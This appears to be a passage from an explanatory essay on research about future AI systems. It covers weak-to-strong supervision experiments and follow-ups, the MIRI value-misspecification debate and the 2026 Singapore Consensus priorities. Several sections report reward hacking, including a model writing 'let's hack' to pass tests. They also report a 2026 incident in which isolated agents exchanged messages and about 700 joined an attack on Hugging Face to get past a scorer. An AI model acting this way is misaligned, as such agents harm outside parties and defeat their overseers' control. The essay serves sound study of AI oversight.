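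The interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%, or roughly 60 to 180 papers in the whole collection. The simpler textbook formula, which adds the same margin on both sides of the observed share, works badly for rare features. If only 2 of the 200 papers looked ahead, its interval would start below zero.

The coders would also have to classify a sample of safety papers in the same way. If 30 of 200 safety papers discussed long-term risks, the share would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10.7% to 20.6%. That would be a higher share than among ethics papers, but 85% of the safety papers would still not discuss long-term risks.

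### Neglect or division of labour?

Even if only 6% of AI ethics papers studied future systems, that would not show that the field neglects them, because researchers specialise. An expert on employment discrimination probably does more good by auditing hiring software than by writing about superintelligence, which she can reasonably leave to safety researchers.

This defence fails if safety researchers don't answer some questions about advanced AI that need an ethicist's expertise, such as who should decide what goals a superintelligent system pursues, or what a fair society would owe to people whose work AGI had made worthless. Before reading any papers, the coders could list questions like these and then look for them in both samples. A low share in ethics would reflect a division of labour if safety papers dealt with these questions well, but it would reflect a gap in the research if safety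 papers covered only the technical side and ethics papers left out the rest.

The existing counts are only weak evidence about which is true. The two fields overlap on the question of whose values an AI system should follow, but only 18 of 3,536 papers bridge them on moral reasoning.

The coders would also need to ask some authors why they left out future systems. One ethicist may leave them out because she trusts safety researchers to cover them, and another because he thinks they are science fiction. Both papers would get the same code, but only the second would support Häggström's complaint.

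## Using present models to study more capable ones

Researchers can sometimes recreate a future AI problem on a smaller scale with present models. In December 2023, a team at OpenAI did this for the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

### A small model teaches a large one

Companies train chatbots partly by having people compare a model's answers, then making the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code followed their instructions or was safe to run, so their feedback would contain mistakes, and it is unclear what a model trained on it would learn.

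In the experiment, a small model stands in for the people and a large one for the future system. For each task, the researchers:

1. trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers, and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes;
2. trained a large model, the student, on those labels;
3. trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do when properly taught. Its score is the ceiling.

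They then calculated the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has closed 12 of the 20 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, for a score of 0.6. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matches the ceiling model despite training on faulty labels.

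The measure doesn't show the size of the gap, since scores of 60%, 61.2% and 62% also give 0.6. Calculating it requires correct answers, which nobody will have for tasks that people can't judge. Researchers can use it to compare training methods today, but a developer couldn't use it to check whether people had supervised a superhuman model well enough.

A student can do better than the labels it learns from because, according to Burns and colleagues, a large model has already learned most of what it needs from its initial training on text, so the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. Suppose the supervisor in the example answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. The student might agree with 55 of the correct answers and 23 of the 40 mistakes. It would be right on the other 17 questions the supervisor got wrong, for a total of 55 + 17 = 72 correct answers.

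### Results by type of task

The researchers used models related to GPT-4, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. They tested the models on three types of task. The first was 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was finding the best move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modelling, which means predicting which of a chatbot's answers people prefer. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots, so this task is the closest to the problem that motivated the experiment.

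| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Most successful change | Gap recovered after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | more than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | reward the student for being confident in its own answers | nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student, up from about 25% |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | train a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one | higher, especially for the largest students |
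| Reward modelling | about 10%, almost never above 20% | first train the student on the text of the conversations, without the ratings | about 10–20 percentage points higher |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but no single change helped in every case. The confidence method slightly reduced the scores of smaller students on language questions. The chain of models gave only small improvements on language and none on reward modelling, where results were weakest overall and success would matter most for aligning a future system. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

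OpenAI's public announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), was more upbeat, claiming that a model at the level of GPT-2 (2019) could bring out most of GPT-4's capabilities. That fairly describes the best results on language questions, but not the results on reward modelling.

The chess result is relevant to an intelligence explosion, because people might hope to align one generation of AI and have it help align the next. Suppose a supervisor scores 50% and the largest model could reach 80%, but teaching it directly recovers none of the gap. Now suppose two models are added in between, with ceilings of 60% and 70%, and each step recovers 40% of the gap between the teacher's score and the student's ceiling. The three students then score 54%, 60.4% and 68.2%, so the chain recovers about 61% of the original gap. This depends on each step working as well as the last, and nobody has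 shown that it would once humans could no longer check the models.

### Differences from the real problem

Burns and colleagues acknowledge two main ways in which their experiment may be easier than supervising a superhuman system.

Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a model trained on human labels could learn to give the answer a person would give, mistakes included. The student models in the experiment had not been trained to predict small models in the same way. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging, but a future model might find human mistakes much easier to copy.

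The other is that GPT-4's training text was written by people and probably contained material similar to many of the test questions. The student may therefore have needed only a hint to produce answers it had effectively seen before. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might not appear in any human text, for example because the model learned it through trial and error, and weak labels might be less able to bring it out.

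The researchers began to address this second problem with an experiment on images. They used labels from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to train models that had already learned from pictures without any labels, and these models did far better than AlexNet. This shows that labels from a weaker model can bring out abilities that a stronger model didn't learn from human answers. But people can easily classify ordinary pictures, so the experiment doesn't test knowledge beyond human level.

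Researchers could test the imitation problem directly by first training the student on large amounts of the supervisor's own output, so that it could predict the supervisor about as easily as a future model might predict people. If the student then recovered much less of the performance gap, the original results were too optimistic. As another check, Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest current models.

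The real problem could also be easier in one respect. People could ask other AI systems to criticise an answer or break a task into parts that people can check, whereas the weak supervisor in the experiment only supplies labels, without such help.

### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly kept the original design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the same three steps and measure, and notes that subsequent work has adopted them. Much of the follow-up research is about how to stop the student from learning its supervisor's mistakes.

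*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses the question mathematically, using simple neural networks. When data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can undo the improvement. The OpenAI team had earlier seen a similar pattern in reward modelling. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even during the first pass through the data. On language questions, stopping training at the best point recovered an extra 15 percentage points of the gap, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find that point.

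*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports less promising results. It examines three approaches in a theoretical framework and finds that all fail its criteria. Brief training on weak labels, for instance, doesn't reliably lead to the right answer even with unlimited data, because the labels are wrong in a consistent direction. The paper proposes a procedure with better theoretical properties but acknowledges that it is impractical.

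*Trust Functions* (2026) tries to identify which of the supervisor's labels are correct by examining a model's internal activity, on the grounds that this should be more reliable than judging by the model's output. The paper's full title describes the results as "near-lossless". Such a method might also reduce the imitation problem if it could recognise human mistakes on questions that people cannot answer. But it would presumably have to learn this from easier questions with known answers, and people may make different kinds of mistakes on hard questions.

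These four papers deal with faulty labels and how to train on them. None of them settles whether the student's advantage came from being bad at imitating its supervisor or from having already seen similar questions. The original experiment is still good evidence that weak supervision can work surprisingly well, but much weaker evidence that it would work on a superhuman system.

### A warning from 2016 and the Hugging Face incident

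The results of earlier attempts are another way to judge research on future systems. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five ways AI systems could cause accidents. One was "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted, such as a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess and so switches off its own vision. The researchers deliberately chose problems that people could study without assuming superintelligence.

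In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and then passed programming tests without solving the problems the tests were meant to check.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was far more serious. Two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had been testing agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible because of an error in the benchmark. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

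METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them on tasks they couldn't complete. Early accounts had said that the agents were looking for answers to their assignment. The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained their results in the intended way, and they attacked a company to get around that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

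The finding about motive is tentative. The investigators inferred it from the agents' messages and written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what caused the behaviour. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that any removals important to the conclusions are noted.

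The incident fits the 2016 description of reward hacking well but goes beyond it. The cleaning robot in that description acts alone and spoils only its own work, whereas these agents cooperated on a large scale and harmed an outside company. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is hard to explain if each agent was only trying to raise its own score. The general problem had been known for years, but the form it took still surprised one of the investigators, who calls the incident a "major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

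The 2016 warning was also easy to get right. It had no date or probability, and with enough systems and enough tests, some system was likely to exploit a flaw in its scoring. The warning was useful because it identified a problem that researchers could start working on. One success doesn't show that long-term concerns are usually correct, because people remember the warnings that came true. A fairer assessment would check every prediction in a set of old papers.

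### Did early writers expect machines to misunderstand us?

Critics often cite a different example of a failed prediction. For years, writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), among them Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrated the danger of AI with stories about machines that follow instructions too literally. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone asks a magical device to get their mother out of a burning building, and it throws her out. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Modern chatbots rarely make mistakes like these.

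Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, makes a more careful version of this criticism. He explicitly rejects the claim that MIRI expected advanced AI not to understand human values. He distinguishes three things:

- a system that understands human values but may not reveal what it knows;
- a function that people can consult, which judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person;
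- a system that pursues those values.

According to Barnett, MIRI's writers thought that building the consultable function would be hard in itself, because human values are complex. GPT-4 largely provides one, since anyone can describe a situation to it and usually get a sensible moral judgement. He therefore thinks MIRI should now consider alignment somewhat easier than it used to, although GPT-4 doesn't solve the problem of getting a system to pursue human values.

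Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected superintelligent AI to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The complexity of human values mattered to his argument because it made them harder to build into a system's goals, and a system can predict those values without having them as goals. A critic of Barnett's argument added that a program could also consult human values by calling a random telephone number and asking whoever answered, but that nobody thinks this solves alignment. Others objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decisions.

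Barnett has a good case about what MIRI wrote. Soares said in 2017 that the serious question was how to make sure "the objectives we've specified are correct", so he was worried about specifying goals as well as making a system pursue them. MIRI's writers were also wrong about timing. Barnett quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's who concedes they had not expected AI to become so good with language before it could match people in general science.

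But the reply is right about the remaining danger. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Unlike the broom, which misunderstood its assignment, they understood the limits of theirs well enough to describe them. This shows that a system can understand what people want and still do something else. It doesn't show that all such systems have bad goals, because the same kinds of models follow most instructions.

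Some of the disagreement is hard to test. One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Another, Vojta Kovarik, argued that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, and that the real question is whether powerful systems would do so reliably under pressure. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could, without adding separate filters, build language models that users couldn't trick into ignoring their safeguards. This standard is useful because testers can check it on present models.

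The weak-to-strong experiment also helps to show the limits of Barnett's argument. A reward model scores answers by how much people would like them, so it is the kind of function he describes, one that can be consulted. Human labels are good enough to train a reward model that matches ordinary human judgement, which is all Barnett asks for. But when the labels came from a much weaker supervisor, the student recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap. A superhuman system may have to be judged on plans that ordinary people can't evaluate, and GPT-4's good answers to everyday moral questions are little evidence about such plans.

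### What researchers prioritised in 2026

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities shows how safety researchers divide their attention between present and future systems. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. Its glossary defines narrow intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, but it groups its recommendations by type of research and by policy area rather than by stage. The table gives one priority from each policy area and the systems that priority mainly concerns.

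| Policy area | Example of a priority | Systems it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | repair software flaws faster | present models and their near successors |
| Biological and chemical security | measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker | present models and their near successors |
| Child safety | remove abuse material from training data | present |
| Mental health | detect models that reinforce users' harmful beliefs | present |
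| AI agents in the economy | confine agents so that their mistakes do little damage | present |
| Models that anyone can download | develop safeguards that users can't easily remove | present models and their near successors |
| Loss of control and automated AI research | check that AI systems supervising other AI can be trusted | present models and far more capable ones |

Only the last area is largely about systems much more capable than today's, and even there, much of the work is on present models. The Consensus judges that current systems are not capable enough to cause a loss of control. But some models can already recognise when they are being tested, which makes test results less trustworthy, and AI companies already use AI to do some of their safety oversight. Researchers who solve these problems will help with today's products and learn something about later systems.

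The priorities that look furthest ahead include methods for controlling systems that may try to undermine their supervisors, ways to assess how likely and how close an unmanageable intelligence explosion is, and scalable oversight, which lets weaker systems supervise stronger ones. The Consensus warns that scalable oversight could also make things worse, because developers could use it to build systems that people can no longer monitor reliably. The same objection applies to weak-to-strong training, which could encourage companies to move faster because getting a model to use all its abilities makes it more useful as well as easier to supervise.

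The list doesn't show how researchers spend their time, and its contributors did not all agree on how to rank the priorities. It also leaves out policy research, but it includes subjects that ethics researchers often study, such as whose preferences an AI system should follow and how AI affects people who don't use it. Future systems therefore appear alongside present harms but get much less space.

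The Consensus also points out that predicting risks is sometimes easier than addressing them. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce the risk, but market incentives had not led companies to act. The EU was similarly slow to add rules for general-purpose models that were already in use.
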